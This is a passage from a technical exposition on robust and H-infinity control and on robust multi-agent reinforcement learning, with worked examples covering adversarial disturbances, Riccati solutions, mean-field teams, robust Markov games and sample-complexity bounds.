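where $Q$, $Q_T$ and $R$ set the penalties for being away from the target and for effort. An adversary with no limit would choose an infinitely large disturbance. The game therefore charges it $\gamma^2$ for each unit of energy, meaning the sum of the squared disturbances, and the two sides play

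$$\min_u\max_w\Big[C-\gamma^2\sum_t\lVert w_t\rVert^2\Big].$$

Suppose a robot at position $x$ has one move to reach position 0, and the cost counts both its final distance from 0 and its effort. The payoff is

$$(x+u+w)^2+u^2-\gamma^2w^2 .$$

If $\gamma^2$ is below 1, a harder push always adds more to the first term than the adversary pays for it, so the payoff has no upper limit. If $\gamma^2$ is above 1, the adversary's best push is $w=(x+u)/(\gamma^2-1)$. Substituting this leaves the robot to minimise

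$$\frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2-1}(x+u)^2+u^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad u=-\frac{\gamma^2}{2\gamma^2-1}\,x .$$

At $\gamma^2=2$, the control is $-2x/3$, the disturbance is $x/3$, and the cost is $2x^2/3$. Without the disturbance, the control would be $-x/2$ and the cost $x^2/2$.

| Price $\gamma^2$ | Control | Cost if no disturbance occurs | Largest ratio of cost to $x^2+w^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | $-0.50x$ | $0.50x^2$ | 1.31 |
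| 2 | $-0.67x$ | $0.56x^2$ | 1.18 |
| 1.1 | $-0.92x$ | $0.85x^2$ | 1.04 |
| Falling to 1 | $-x$ | $x^2$ | 1.00 |

A lower price makes the adversary stronger and the robot more forceful.

When $\gamma^2$ is above 1, the payoff is convex in $u$ and concave in $w$, so there is a saddle point and it doesn't matter who moves first. When $\gamma^2$ is between one half and 1, a robot that sees the push before it moves can keep the payoff finite, but a robot that has to commit first cannot.

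### The attenuation level

The last column of the table measures how strongly a controller lets disturbances through. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, treat an unknown starting state as part of the disturbance, as the table does. With the simplest weighting of the starting state, a controller achieves attenuation level $\gamma$ if

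$$C\;\le\;\gamma^2\Big(\lVert x_0\rVert^2+\sum_t\lVert w_t\rVert^2\Big)$$

for every starting state and every disturbance. Costs and energies are squares, so $\gamma$ itself limits the ratio of their square roots.

Moving the right-hand side to the left turns this condition into a game. The difference must be at most zero for every disturbance, including the worst one, so some controller achieves level $\gamma$ exactly when the team can keep the maximum of $C-\gamma^2(\lVert x_0\rVert^2+\sum_t\lVert w_t\rVert^2)$ at or below zero. In the one-move example, subtracting the starting-position term $\gamma^2x^2$ from the value of the game gives $\frac{\gamma^2}{2\gamma^2-1}x^2-\gamma^2x^2$. This is negative for every $\gamma^2$ above 1, so all those levels are achievable.

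Engineers call this approach H-infinity control, after the symbol for the largest amplification of a disturbance at any frequency. Designers normally pick a $\gamma$ somewhat larger than the smallest achievable level because, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues warn, a controller tuned to that minimum can be too sensitive to model error to use.

The same controller also solves a problem with no adversary. Suppose $w$ is random noise with a standard normal distribution, and the robot minimises

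$$2\gamma^2\log\mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\big(\tfrac{1}{2\gamma^2}\,C\big)\Big].$$

The exponential gives extra weight to very high costs. In the one-move example, this expression equals the robot's worst-case cost in the game plus a constant, and the expression is infinite if $\gamma^2$ is 1 or less. A risk-averse team therefore behaves like a team that expects an opponent.

### From disturbances to model errors

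A limit on how much a controlled system amplifies disturbances also protects against a wrong model. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Cui, Başar and Jiang, 2022) treats the mismatch between model and reality as a second system that takes in the current state and control and produces an extra disturbance. If the controlled system amplifies disturbances by less than a factor of $\gamma$, and the mismatch amplifies its input by at most a factor of $1/\gamma$, then the small-gain theorem guarantees that the real system is stable, because any error shrinks on each trip around the loop between the two.

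The robot now moves indefinitely, with $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t$, a cost of $x_t^2+u_t^2$ per step and control $u_t=-kx_t$. Without disturbances, the best $k$ is 0.618. That controller amplifies disturbances by a factor of up to 1.90, so it tolerates mismatches up to $1/1.90=0.526$. The controller with $k=1$ amplifies them by a factor of at most 1.41 and tolerates mismatches up to 0.707.

Suppose the true system multiplies the position by 1.447 at every step instead of 1, and the motor delivers only 72.3% of its intended force. The size of this mismatch is $\sqrt{0.447^2+0.277^2}=0.526$. The first controller then leaves the position unchanged from step to step, and a slightly larger error of the same kind would make the robot move farther from the target at every step. With $k=1$, the distance from the target still falls by 28% per step.

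The guarantee covers every mismatch up to a given size, so it is conservative for particular ones. For example, if only the position multiplier is wrong, the first controller can handle an error of up to 0.618. The mismatch can also be nonlinear. Zhang, Hu and Başar point out in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that the disturbance can represent what a linear approximation leaves out of a nonlinear system.

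### Several steps

With more than one step, the designer works backwards as in dynamic programming. The cost from any step onwards is a quadratic function $x^{\top}P_tx$, so a single matrix $P_t$ replaces the table of state values. Start with $P_T=Q_T$ and compute

$$P_t=Q+A^{\top}P_{t+1}\Lambda_t^{-1}A,\qquad \Lambda_t=I+\big(BR^{-1}B^{\top}-\gamma^{-2}DD^{\top}\big)P_{t+1}.$$

This is a Riccati equation, and the team's control is $u_t=-R^{-1}B^{\top}P_{t+1}\Lambda_t^{-1}A\,x_t$. In the one-move example, $\Lambda=1.5$ at $\gamma^2=2$, so the control is again $-2x/3$. For ten robots, each with two position and two velocity coordinates, $P_t$ has only 820 distinct entries.

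The equations describe a saddle point if $\gamma^2I-D^{\top}P_{t+1}D$ is positive definite at every step, meaning that the penalty on a disturbance exceeds the later cost it can cause. Zhang and colleagues call this condition almost necessary. If the matrix has a negative eigenvalue, the adversary can make the cost arbitrarily large.

Longer tasks need a larger penalty $\gamma^2$ on pushes because a push has more time to do damage. If the robot's loss is $x^2+u^2$ at each step and $x^2$ at the end, the game has a solution only if $\gamma^2$ is above 1 for one step, above 1.71 for two, and at least 2 for tasks of any length.

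Neither side randomises at this saddle point, so the team doesn't need the hidden shared coin of the two-bridges game. Each member can compute their own part of $u_t$ but needs to see the joint state to do so.

### The price of robustness

The robust robot in the first example performs 11% worse than necessary when no disturbance occurs. Lee, Zhang and colleagues study this loss for general linear systems in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022). They note that H-infinity controllers tend to be too conservative, while controllers designed only for random noise can be extremely fragile.

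In the one-move example the loss is $x^2/\big(2(2\gamma^2-1)^2\big)$, so doubling a large $\gamma$ cuts the loss about sixteenfold. Lee and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that also scale as $\gamma^{-4}$ for systems with many state variables. The upper bound is small if the controls can easily steer the system in every direction, and the lower bound is large if disturbances build up strongly in some direction under the ordinary controller. A designer can use both facts before choosing $\gamma$, although the constants in the bounds may leave a wide gap between them.

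Many designers find it more natural to limit the size of a disturbance than to penalize it. The two approaches can give the same controller. At $\gamma^2=2$ the worst push is $x/3$, and $-2x/3$ is also the best control against an adversary that faces no penalty but cannot push harder than $x/3$. For disturbances that mix random noise with an adversarial part of limited average energy, Lee and colleagues find the matching $\gamma$ by bisection. The resulting controller depends on the amount of random noise, whereas the ordinary linear-quadratic controller does not.

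Data can also make a robust controller less cautious. *A Set-Theoretic Robust Control Approach for Linear Quadratic Games with Unknown Counterparts* (Bianchin, Lefringhausen and colleagues, 2025) considers an opponent with its own cost and an unknown linear strategy. Each observation rules out some strategies, and the controller only has to keep the system stable for those that remain. Suppose the opponent pushes with force $\ell x$ and unknown disturbances change the total by at most 0.2. A total push of 1.0 at $x=2$ puts $\ell$ between 0.4 and 0.6, and a total push of 2.3 at $x=4$ narrows the range to between 0.525 and 0.6. With $n$ state variables, however, the set of remaining strategies has $n^2$ dimensions, and the method requires listing its corners. This would be impractical with forty state variables, where the set has 1,600 dimensions.

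### Why adversarial training can destabilise the system

When the model is unknown, designers often learn the control matrix from simulated runs. In a popular scheme that Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, a protagonist and an adversary take turns, each improving for a while as the other stays fixed. Zhang, Hu and Başar tested this scheme in 2020 on a system with a single state variable,

$$x_{t+1}=2.7x_t-0.45u_t-0.15w_t,$$

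with a payoff of $x_t^2+u_t^2-2.07w_t^2$ per step. Write $u=kx$ for the control and $w=\ell x$ for the disturbance. Without control, the state nearly triples at every step. Any $k$ between 3.78 and 8.22 makes it shrink when there is no disturbance. Only values between about 4.95 and 6.66 keep the worst-case payoff finite when the adversary is active, and the saddle point is at $k=5.50$.

Suppose training starts at $k=4.6$, which shrinks the state to 63% of its size at each step. The adversary then improves its own policy, and at $\ell=-2.47$ the state stops shrinking. The state and control terms add $22.2x^2$ to the payoff at each step and the adversary's penalty subtracts only $12.6x^2$, so the payoff grows without limit. Zhang, Hu and Başar found that the adversary's gradient steps led straight to this instability, even though they computed the gradients exactly and used tiny steps.

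The alternating scheme is unsafe even when it starts from a robust controller. At $k=6.6$ the adversary's best reply is a finite $\ell=2.56$, and the system remains stable. But if the team trains against this fixed adversary, the adversary's penalty of $13.6x^2$ per step counts as a gain for the team, so the team does better by letting the state stay large.

| Team's control $k$ | Total cost against the fixed adversary, per unit of $x_0^2$ |
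|---|---|
| 6.6 | 54.1 |
| 5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 4.6 |
| 3.5 | −0.8 |
| 3 | −53.8 |

The cost decreases without bound as $k$ approaches 2.92, where the state stops shrinking. The adversary's policy is held fixed here, but a real adversary would change its policy long before $k$ reached that value.

### Restoring convergence

Zhang, Hu and Başar proved that a double loop avoids both failures. As in IPGMax, the adversary reaches its best reply after every small step by the team, restarting each time from a stabilising policy such as no disturbance. The team must start from a controller that keeps the worst-case payoff finite. It then follows the natural gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient to correct for the typical size of the state variables. With a small enough step size, every controller along the way remains robust, and the error falls at least as fast as one over the number of team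 steps.

The type of gradient matters because the worst-case cost stays finite up to the edge of the robust range. In ordinary linear-quadratic control, the cost rises to infinity as a controller approaches instability, so a method that always lowers the cost can't cross the boundary. In the robust version, the worst-case cost is $34.0x_0^2$ at the saddle point and only $48.4x_0^2$ at the edge, near $k=4.95$, but infinite just past it. With many state variables, a step could lower the average cost and still cross this edge. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2021 that natural gradient steps lower the worst-case cost from every starting state at once, which keeps the controller inside the robust set. Ordinary gradient steps lower only an average over starting states, so they have no such guarantee.

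The designer still needs a robust starting controller. To get one, Zhang, Hu and Başar propose taking any controller that stabilises the undisturbed system and gradually changing it to amplify disturbances less. Starting from $k=4.6$, this raises $k$ past 4.95. In their test, even the simple scheme in which the two sides alternate single steps converged quickly from the resulting controller. They also found cases where training failed from a robust start when the adversary took several steps per turn but too few to reach its best reply. They left open exactly which starting points are safe for the simpler schemes.

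Learning from simulated runs adds errors to every gradient. In 2021, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues were the first to prove that a method of this kind finds the robust controller from a finite number of runs without knowing the model. Cui and colleagues proved that if the error at each step is small, the double loop ends near the best controller. They also proved that the adversary does not need more and more training as the team improves. Without that guarantee, the inner loop, which trains the adversary, could become impractically long.

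The problem also arises in nonlinear systems. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) observe that when a system is hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. Training against that adversary can bias the data and make the final policy less robust.

### Very large teams

The Riccati equation avoids the table of joint states, but its solution assumes that somebody sees the whole joint state. In Zaman and colleagues' 2024 model, each of $N$ agents sees only its own state $x^i$ and the team average $\bar x$. Its dynamics are

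$$x^i_{t+1}=Ax^i_t+\bar A\bar x_t+Bu^i_t+\bar B\bar u_t+w^i_t+\bar w_t+\text{noise},$$

where bars denote averages over the team. The noise has a private part for each agent and a common part that hits everyone, and both have known distributions. The disturbances $w^i$ have no known distribution. The cost penalises the distance of each agent from the average, the distance of the average from zero, and the corresponding control effort. The aim is a controller whose average cost per agent is at most $\gamma^2$ times the average energy of the disturbances and noise.

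Zaman and colleagues note that standard robust control theory assumes a single decision-maker and doesn't cover agents with different information. They could not derive a condition for an achievable $\gamma$ directly for a finite team, so they first solved the problem for infinitely many agents. This gives a mean-field-type game, in which a typical agent's cost and dynamics depend on the population average.

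In the infinite team, the problem splits into two ordinary zero-sum games. One concerns each agent's deviation from the average, $x^i-\bar x$, and the other concerns the average itself. Each has its own Riccati equation, whose size does not depend on the number of agents. The solution has the form

$$u^i=-K\,(x^i-\bar x)-L\,\bar x .$$

The split works because deviations from the average always sum to zero, so the cost has no terms that mix them with the average. As a one-move example, let every robot follow $x^i+0.5\bar x+u^i+w^i$, so that the average drifts away from zero, and let $\gamma^2=2$. The deviations follow the earlier one-move game, so $K=2/3$. The average behaves as if it started at $1.5\bar x$, so $L=\tfrac23\times1.5=1$. Robots at positions 1, 2 and 6 have an average of 3 and choose controls of −1.67, −2.33 and −5.

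This split is exact even for three robots. Team size matters because private random noise averages out completely only in an infinite team. In a team of $N$, the averaged noise has $1/N$ times the variance of one agent's noise, so for 1,000 agents its standard deviation is about 3% of a single agent's.

Let $M_t$ and $\bar M_t$ be the Riccati solutions for the deviations and the average. Zaman and colleagues certify $\gamma$ for the finite team if two conditions hold. The price $\gamma^2$ must exceed every eigenvalue of these matrices, as in the ordinary game, and

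$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{Tr}\big[(M_t-\gamma^2I)\Sigma+(\bar M_t-\gamma^2I)\bar\Sigma\big]+\mathrm{Tr}\big[M_0\Sigma^0+\bar M_0\bar\Sigma^0\big]\;\le\;-\frac{CT}{N}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ and $\bar\Sigma$ are the covariances of the private and common noise, $\Sigma^0$ and $\bar\Sigma^0$ are those of the starting states, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the model. For an infinite team, the right-hand side is zero.

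The left-hand side compares the cost that randomness causes with the amount the noise energy allows. For robots with $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t$ plus noise, two steps and $\gamma^2=3$, the deviation part is $-3.4$ times the noise variance plus 1.77 times the starting variance. It is negative if the starting variance is less than about 1.9 times the variance of one step's noise. The required margin grows with the horizon and shrinks with the size of the team. For $T=3$ it is $0.003C$ with 1,000 agents and $0.3C$ with 10. Designers must compute $C$ for their own system to know how large the team needs to be.

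### Learning backwards in time

Running gradient descent-ascent on the controllers for all time steps at once can fail because the cost is neither convex in the team's matrices nor concave in the adversary's. Zaman and colleagues avoid this with receding-horizon gradient descent-ascent, which learns the controllers one time step at a time, starting from the last.

1. Begin at the last decision, step $T-1$, with all matrices for that step set to zero.
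2. Try many small random changes to the matrices and record the resulting costs. This gives an estimate of the gradient without a model of the system.
3. Move the team's matrices downhill and the adversary's uphill at the same time, and scale them back if they exceed a set size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the matrices settle.
5. Fix them, go back one time step and start again.

With all later matrices fixed, the problem at each step is convex for the team and concave for the adversary. In the one-move game at $\gamma^2=2$, with $u=-kx$ and $w=\ell x$, plain gradient steps of size 0.1 starting from zero come within 0.001 of the solution $k=\tfrac23$, $\ell=\tfrac13$ after 20 rounds. Each side's own quadratic cost moves its steps towards the solution, and the $xy$ game has no such cost.

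For an error of $\varepsilon$ at one time step, the number of iterations grows as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and the number of random trials per gradient as $1/\varepsilon$. Zaman and colleagues also prove that small errors at later steps cause only proportionally small errors at earlier ones.

The later errors do have to be small. Suppose the robot has two steps, a cost of $x^2+u^2$ per step, a final cost of $x^2$ and $\gamma^2=1.9$, where $\gamma^2$ is the adversary's penalty per unit of squared push. If both sides play the last step well, the cost from there on is $1.68x^2$, and 1.68 is below the penalty. If neither has learned anything and both do nothing, as at the start of a method that trains both steps together, the cost is $2x^2$. A push at the first step then raises the cost by more than the adversary's penalty, and the adversary's gradient drives it to ever larger pushes.

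### What the experiments show

Zaman and colleagues first ran their algorithm with 1,000 agents, a horizon of 3, and two state and two control variables per agent. They used 1,000 iterations per time step and 50,000 random trials per gradient. The distance to the equilibrium matrices fell, with some noise, along roughly the same path as in a version with exact gradients. The exact version also converged with a horizon of 15. The sampling effort was large for such a small problem, at about 150 million trials for each side to find 48 numbers in all.

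They then compared the backward method with a version of MADDPG, a standard multi-agent learning algorithm, that trains all time steps together. Both methods used exact gradients. At horizons of 2, 3, 4 and 5, the baseline diverged until it hit the size limit on its matrices, and only later began to converge. This delay grew with the horizon. The backward method did not diverge in this way.

This comparison is good evidence for the order of learning, since the two methods differed mainly in that respect. It is weaker evidence about robustness, because the experiments measured the distance to the known equilibrium and did not test the controllers on a system whose dynamics differed from the model. Zaman and colleagues leave concrete applications to future work.

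### Where the model stops applying

The agents must have the same dynamics and costs, which rules out a mixed team of drones and trucks. Each agent must also know the exact team average at every step, which requires either communication or a central sensor. Quadratic costs can't express a wall or a ban on two robots occupying the same cell.

The guarantee also applies to averages over agents. A gust with energy 1,000 that hits one agent out of 1,000 counts the same as a gust with energy 1 on every agent, and the whole cost may fall on the agent it hits. In the formal statement, the disturbance to an agent depends only on that agent's state and the average, so the guarantee does not cover a fault that spreads from one particular robot to its neighbour.

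Nonlinear dynamics are harder because an agent needs to know more than the team's average state. Suppose the robots move between 100 cells and slow down where it is crowded. Each robot's best move then depends on the share of the team in every cell, which takes 99 numbers to describe instead of one average position. The cost is no longer a quadratic function of those numbers, so no Riccati equation describes it. Mathematicians have studied zero-sum mean-field games outside the linear case, including games between two very large teams and games on Markov chains. Learning methods for cooperative mean-field control also exist, but according to Zaman and colleagues they need samples from the true system, so they offer no protection when the simulator is wrong.

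## Agents with separate goals, and the samples needed to learn

The agents of a very large linear team share one cost, so one adversary can work against all of them. Cars from rival companies that meet at a junction have separate goals. A model error that hurts one car may help another, so no single adversary can represent the worst case for both. Each agent therefore gets its own adversary. In *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024) count $2n$ players in such a game, with $n$ agents and $n$ adversaries. The game is usually not zero-sum, even if the agents' own rewards are exactly opposed.

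### One adversary for each agent

The general model comes from operations research, where Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall (2011), in *Discounted Robust Stochastic Games and an Application to Queueing Control*, called it a robust stochastic game. Machine-learning researchers call it a robust Markov game. Agent $i$ has its own reward $r_i$ and allows for every combination of rewards and transition probabilities in an uncertainty set $\mathcal U_i(s)$. If the other agents' policies $\pi_j$ stay fixed, agent $i$'s robust value satisfies

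$$v_i(s)=\max_{\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)}\;\min_{(r_i,P)\in\mathcal U_i(s)}\;\sum_{a}\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\prod_{j\ne i}\pi_j(a_j\mid s)\Big[r_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_i(s')\Big].$$

In a robust Nash equilibrium, every agent's policy attains the maximum in its own equation.

Kardeş and colleagues proved that such an equilibrium exists if the game has finitely many states and actions, the uncertainty sets are closed and bounded, and the agents use policies that depend only on the current state. With the other agents' policies fixed, agent $i$ faces an ordinary robust decision process, which has exactly one value. The agent's worst-case payoff is a minimum of functions that are linear in its own action probabilities, so it is concave, and the agent's best replies form a convex set. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then yields policies that are best replies to one another. The argument still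 works if some agents use only the nominal model.

As in any equilibrium between players with unrelated goals, agent $i$'s robust value holds only while the other agents keep to their policies.

### Opponents who prepare for different worlds

Kardeş and colleagues tested the model on a queue of data packets. A router admits a packet every 10 or 25 seconds on average, and a service provider processes one every 11 or 20 seconds. Each side receives what the other pays, so the game is zero-sum. The actual service time may differ from the intended one by a margin, which grew from 1 second to 9 across five versions of the game.

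A long queue costs the router money and earns the provider money. The router therefore prepares for slow service, and the provider prepares for fast service. Starting from an empty queue, they arrive at these values:

| Margin | Least the provider expects to earn | Most the router expects to pay | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,185.3 | 1,192.2 | 1,192 |
| 5 seconds | 1,175.4 | 1,210.5 | 1,193 |
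| 9 seconds | 1,168.8 | 1,232.9 | 1,192 |

In a zero-sum game the two middle columns would be equal. Here the gap between them grows with the margin because each side prepares for a different model of the environment, and the two models cannot both be correct.

Robust policies brought a modest benefit in this test. Over 300 simulated runs of each version, they earned about the same on average as the nominal policies, and the standard deviation of their results was lower by about 2% at the smallest margin, 14% at a margin of 7 seconds and 6% at 9 seconds. Kardeş and colleagues attribute the weaker result at the largest margin to excessive caution. The simulation drew service rates at random from the permitted range, so it measured sensitivity to ordinary variation, not worst-case performance.

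To compute the equilibria, they wrote the equilibrium conditions as a system of equations containing products of the players' probabilities. A general-purpose solver took up to four minutes on this game, which has about 30 states and two actions per player.

### Early learning algorithms

The model entered multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020, when Zhang, Sun and colleagues proposed two algorithms for it in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*. Autonomous car racing motivated the work, because policies trained in simulation often did badly on a real track. The paper concentrates on uncertain rewards, since competing cars' objectives are rarely known exactly.

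Nash Q-learning extends Q-learning to agents with separate goals. Like minimax-Q, it stores a value for every combination of state and joint action, but it needs a separate table for each agent and must at every update compute a Nash equilibrium of the game these tables define. Computing that equilibrium is hard in general, and the convergence proof holds only under restrictive conditions.

The other algorithm represents the agents and their adversaries with parameterised functions such as neural networks. Each adversary outputs a reward for every joint action and updates its parameters along its own gradient, which depends on how often the agents visit each state and take each joint action there. It therefore lowers rewards most for the states and joint actions that occur most often. In standard cooperative and competitive test environments with uncertain rewards, this algorithm outperformed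 several methods that ignored the uncertainty.

### Why a robust Nash equilibrium is hard to compute

Two players choose simultaneously, and Column pays Row the amount in the table. Both players know two of the entries exactly, but the other two could be anything between −3 and 3.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays top** | 1 | −3 to 3 |
| **Row plays bottom** | −3 to 3 | −1 |

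Row and Column each fear losing 3 in either uncertain square, so both want to avoid those squares, even though every payment is a transfer from one to the other. Row prefers top left and Column prefers bottom right, and each of these squares is a robust Nash equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, both randomise and each has a worst-case expected payoff of −1.67. The equilibria therefore have different values, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game without uncertainty.

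This construction can encode any two-player game as an uncertain zero-sum game. Let $A$ be Row's payoffs and $B$ Column's payoffs in the original game, and let each entry of the zero-sum table range from $A-c$ to $c-B$ for a large constant $c$. Row's worst case is then $A-c$ and Column's is $B-c$. Subtracting a constant doesn't change either player's preferences, so the robust equilibria of the new game are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original. The table above encodes a game in which the players earn 4 and 2 at top left, 2 and 4 at bottom right, and nothing elsewhere, with $c=3$. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-hard, so a fast method for the uncertain zero-sum game is unlikely to exist. McMahan, Artiglio and Xie proved that solving the uncertain game is PPAD-hard in *Roping in Uncertainty*.

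They also proved that, when the uncertainty is rectangular by state, finding a robust Nash equilibrium is equivalent to finding an ordinary one in a game with a penalty on the policies. For example, if an agent's vector of rewards in a state can differ from the estimate by a vector of length at most $\alpha$, its worst-case expected reward there is the estimated expected reward minus $\alpha$ times the length of the vector of joint-action probabilities. That length is 1 if the agents always take the same joint action and $\tfrac12$ if they play four joint actions with equal probability. Robustness to reward errors thus acts like a bonus for randomness, and some games with such a bonus are easy to solve.

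Most work on learning in robust Markov games instead looks for a robust coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the agents receive joint recommendations, and no agent can improve its own worst case by deciding in advance to ignore them. In the table above, a shared coin could recommend top left or bottom right with equal probability. Each player's worst-case average is then 0, while a player who ignores the coin gets at most −1. A designer who knows the worst-case payoff of each joint action can find such an equilibrium with a linear program. However, the agents need a source of correlated recommendations, which self-interested agents may not want to share.

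### Two cities with nearly the same law enforcement

Shi and colleagues illustrate the need for robustness with a fisherman and a police officer. In each round, the fisherman fishes legally or illegally and the officer patrols or stays at the station. The fisherman loses 1 by fishing legally. Illegal fishing is punished with probability $p$, whether or not the officer patrols, and the fisherman loses 20 if punished and nothing otherwise. After 100 punishments, the fisherman loses the licence.

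The expected loss from illegal fishing is $20p$, so it is worthwhile only if $p$ is below 0.05. In city A, where $p=0.049$, the fisherman always fishes illegally, the officer always patrols, and the fisherman loses the licence after about 2,000 rounds. In city B, where $p=0.051$, the fisherman always fishes legally, the officer stays at the station, and nobody is ever punished. Policies learned in simulators of the two cities therefore lead to very different outcomes.

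If both players allow for an error of 0.005 in $p$, the worst case in city A is $p=0.054$, which raises the expected cost of illegal fishing to 1.08. In city B, the worst case is $p=0.056$ and the cost is 1.12. The fisherman fishes legally in both cities, and the two robust equilibria are the same.

The example is less favourable to robustness than it looks. The allowance only moves the threshold from 0.05 to 0.045, so cities with estimates of 0.0449 and 0.0451 would still get opposite policies. In city A, the switch to legal fishing also lowers both players' payoffs. The fisherman loses only 0.02 a round, but the officer's payoff falls from 2.90 to 1, because the officer gets the highest payoff from patrolling against illegal fishing.

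*Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) uses a stricter definition of robustness, which requires the policies to form an equilibrium in every model in the uncertainty set, rather than comparing each agent's worst cases. No such equilibrium exists in this example. In city A, illegal fishing is better by 0.12 a round if $p$ is 0.044, and legal fishing is better by 0.08 if $p$ is 0.054, so no policy is a best reply in both models. He and Parker note that this can happen even if every model in the set has its own equilibrium. An approximate equilibrium may still exist, but the error it must allow grows with the number of rounds.

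### Counting samples

Learning theorists usually assume a generative model when they count the samples a method needs. This is a simulator that returns a random next state for any state, joint action and time step the learner chooses, so the learner does not have to explore to reach rare states. The simulator follows the nominal model, and the learner must find policies that form a robust equilibrium to within an error $\varepsilon$.

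Let the game have $S$ states, $H$ steps, and rewards between 0 and 1, and let agent $i$ have $A_i$ actions. Each agent chooses a radius and places a total variation ball of that radius around every next-state distribution. Let $D = \min(H, 1/\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the smallest radius any agent uses.

The algorithm of Shi and colleagues works as follows.

1. Sample the same number of next states for each combination of state, joint action and time step, and use the observed frequencies as the nominal model.
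2. Start at the last step. For every state and joint action, compute each agent's reward plus its worst-case future value.
3. Treat these numbers as a payoff table for the state, and compute an equilibrium of it.
4. Use the agents' equilibrium payoffs as future values for the step before, and repeat.

Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it needs

$$\frac{S\,H^3 D\,\prod_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

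samples for a robust Nash equilibrium, a correlated equilibrium or a coarse correlated one. An earlier bound grew with the fourth power of $S$ and the cube of the number of joint actions.

A larger uncertainty radius $\rho$ reduces the number of samples needed. In each step, the adversary can move probability $\rho$ from good states to the worst one, which shrinks the gap between the best and worst future values by a factor of $1-\rho$. The gap therefore never exceeds $1/\rho$. At a radius of 0.5 it is at most 2, whereas in a ten-step game without an adversary it can reach 10. The best comparable method for ordinary Markov games needs $SH^4\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ samples, so the robust problem is never harder by this measure.

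Shi and colleagues also proved that no method that fixes its samples in advance can succeed in every game with fewer than about $SH^3D\max_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ samples. This lower bound matches the upper bound except that it contains the largest action count instead of the product of all the action counts. For ten agents with five actions each, that factor is 5 in the lower bound and 9,765,625 in the upper bound.

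### Why averaging fails

In ordinary Markov games, the number of samples needed to learn need not grow with the product of the agents' action counts. Each agent can learn only the values of its own actions and treat the other agents as part of the environment. One sampled next state is enough for each update, because its value on average equals the expected future value, whichever joint action produced it.

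*Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) uses a small example to show why the same approach fails with total variation balls. Suppose the radius is $\tfrac12$, a bad state has a future value of 0, and a good state has a future value of 1. The other agents randomise evenly between two joint actions, one that always leads to the bad state and one that always leads to the good state.

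| Next-state distribution | Expected future value | Worst-case future value |
|---|---|---|
| Always the bad state | 0 | 0 |
| Always the good state | 1 | ½ |
| Average of the two | ½ | 0 |

The agent's robust payoff is the average of the worst cases for the two joint actions, which is $\tfrac14$. If the agent pooled its experience of both joint actions and then took the worst case, it would get 0, because the adversary can remove a probability of $\tfrac12$, which is the entire chance of success in the pooled distribution but only half of it for a joint action that is certain to succeed.

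No function of a single next state has an average equal to the worst-case value for every joint action. If its averages were correct for the two joint actions, its average under the pooled distribution would be halfway between them, at $\tfrac14$. But a joint action that leads to each state half the time has a worst case of 0, so the function would be wrong there. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating every joint action separately, which is why their bound contains the product.

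### Changing the uncertainty set

Some researchers have removed the obstacle by redefining the adversary's options. In a later paper, also from 2024, Shi and co-authors centre agent $i$'s ball on the distribution that the pooled experience describes, averaged over the other agents' actions. In the example they would simply take 0 as the right answer. Gai and Shi (2026), in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, defend this set as closer to how people deal with uncertainty, since people respond to the combined effect of everyone else rather than to each person's behaviour separately. The number of samples then grows with the sum of the action counts:

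$$\frac{S\,H^6 D\,\sum_i A_i}{\varepsilon^4}.$$

However, the set now depends on the policies, so the possibilities an agent guards against change whenever another agent changes its behaviour. For the same policies and future values, the worst-case value from pooling first is never higher than the one from the standard set.

Jiao and Li (2024), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use contamination sets, in which the adversary sends the agents to the worst state with a fixed probability $R$. The worst case is $1-R$ times the expected future value plus $R$ times the lowest one. With $R=\tfrac12$, the three distributions in the example have worst cases of 0, $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac14$, so averaging gives the right answer. The method needs about

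$$\frac{S\,H^3 D\,\sum_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, with $D$ now the smaller of $H$ and $1/R$. Jiao and Li also proved a lower bound that matches this when the number of agents is fixed.

For two opposed players, their method also finds a robust Nash equilibrium with the same number of samples. The hardness result of McMahan and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because a contamination adversary applies the same rule to every joint action, multiplying the expected future value by $1-R$ and adding $R$ times the lowest future value. The two players' rewards sum to zero, so if their future values add up to the same constant in every state, their worst-case payoffs add up to the same number for every joint action. The resulting constant-sum game is as easy to solve as a zero-sum one.

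However, a level $R$ that is the same everywhere cannot represent one joint action being riskier than another, as in the load-carrying example.

### Sampling in batches

Wang's method, from November 2026, keeps the standard uncertainty set, which puts a total variation ball around each joint action's distribution. It works backwards through the time steps and repeats the following round many times in each state.

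1. Each agent draws an action from its current mixed strategy.
2. The simulator returns a batch of $n$ next states for the resulting joint action.
3. Each agent computes the worst case of the batch, using its own radius and its own future values, and adds its reward.
4. Each agent adjusts its strategy in light of the payoff of the action it has just played.

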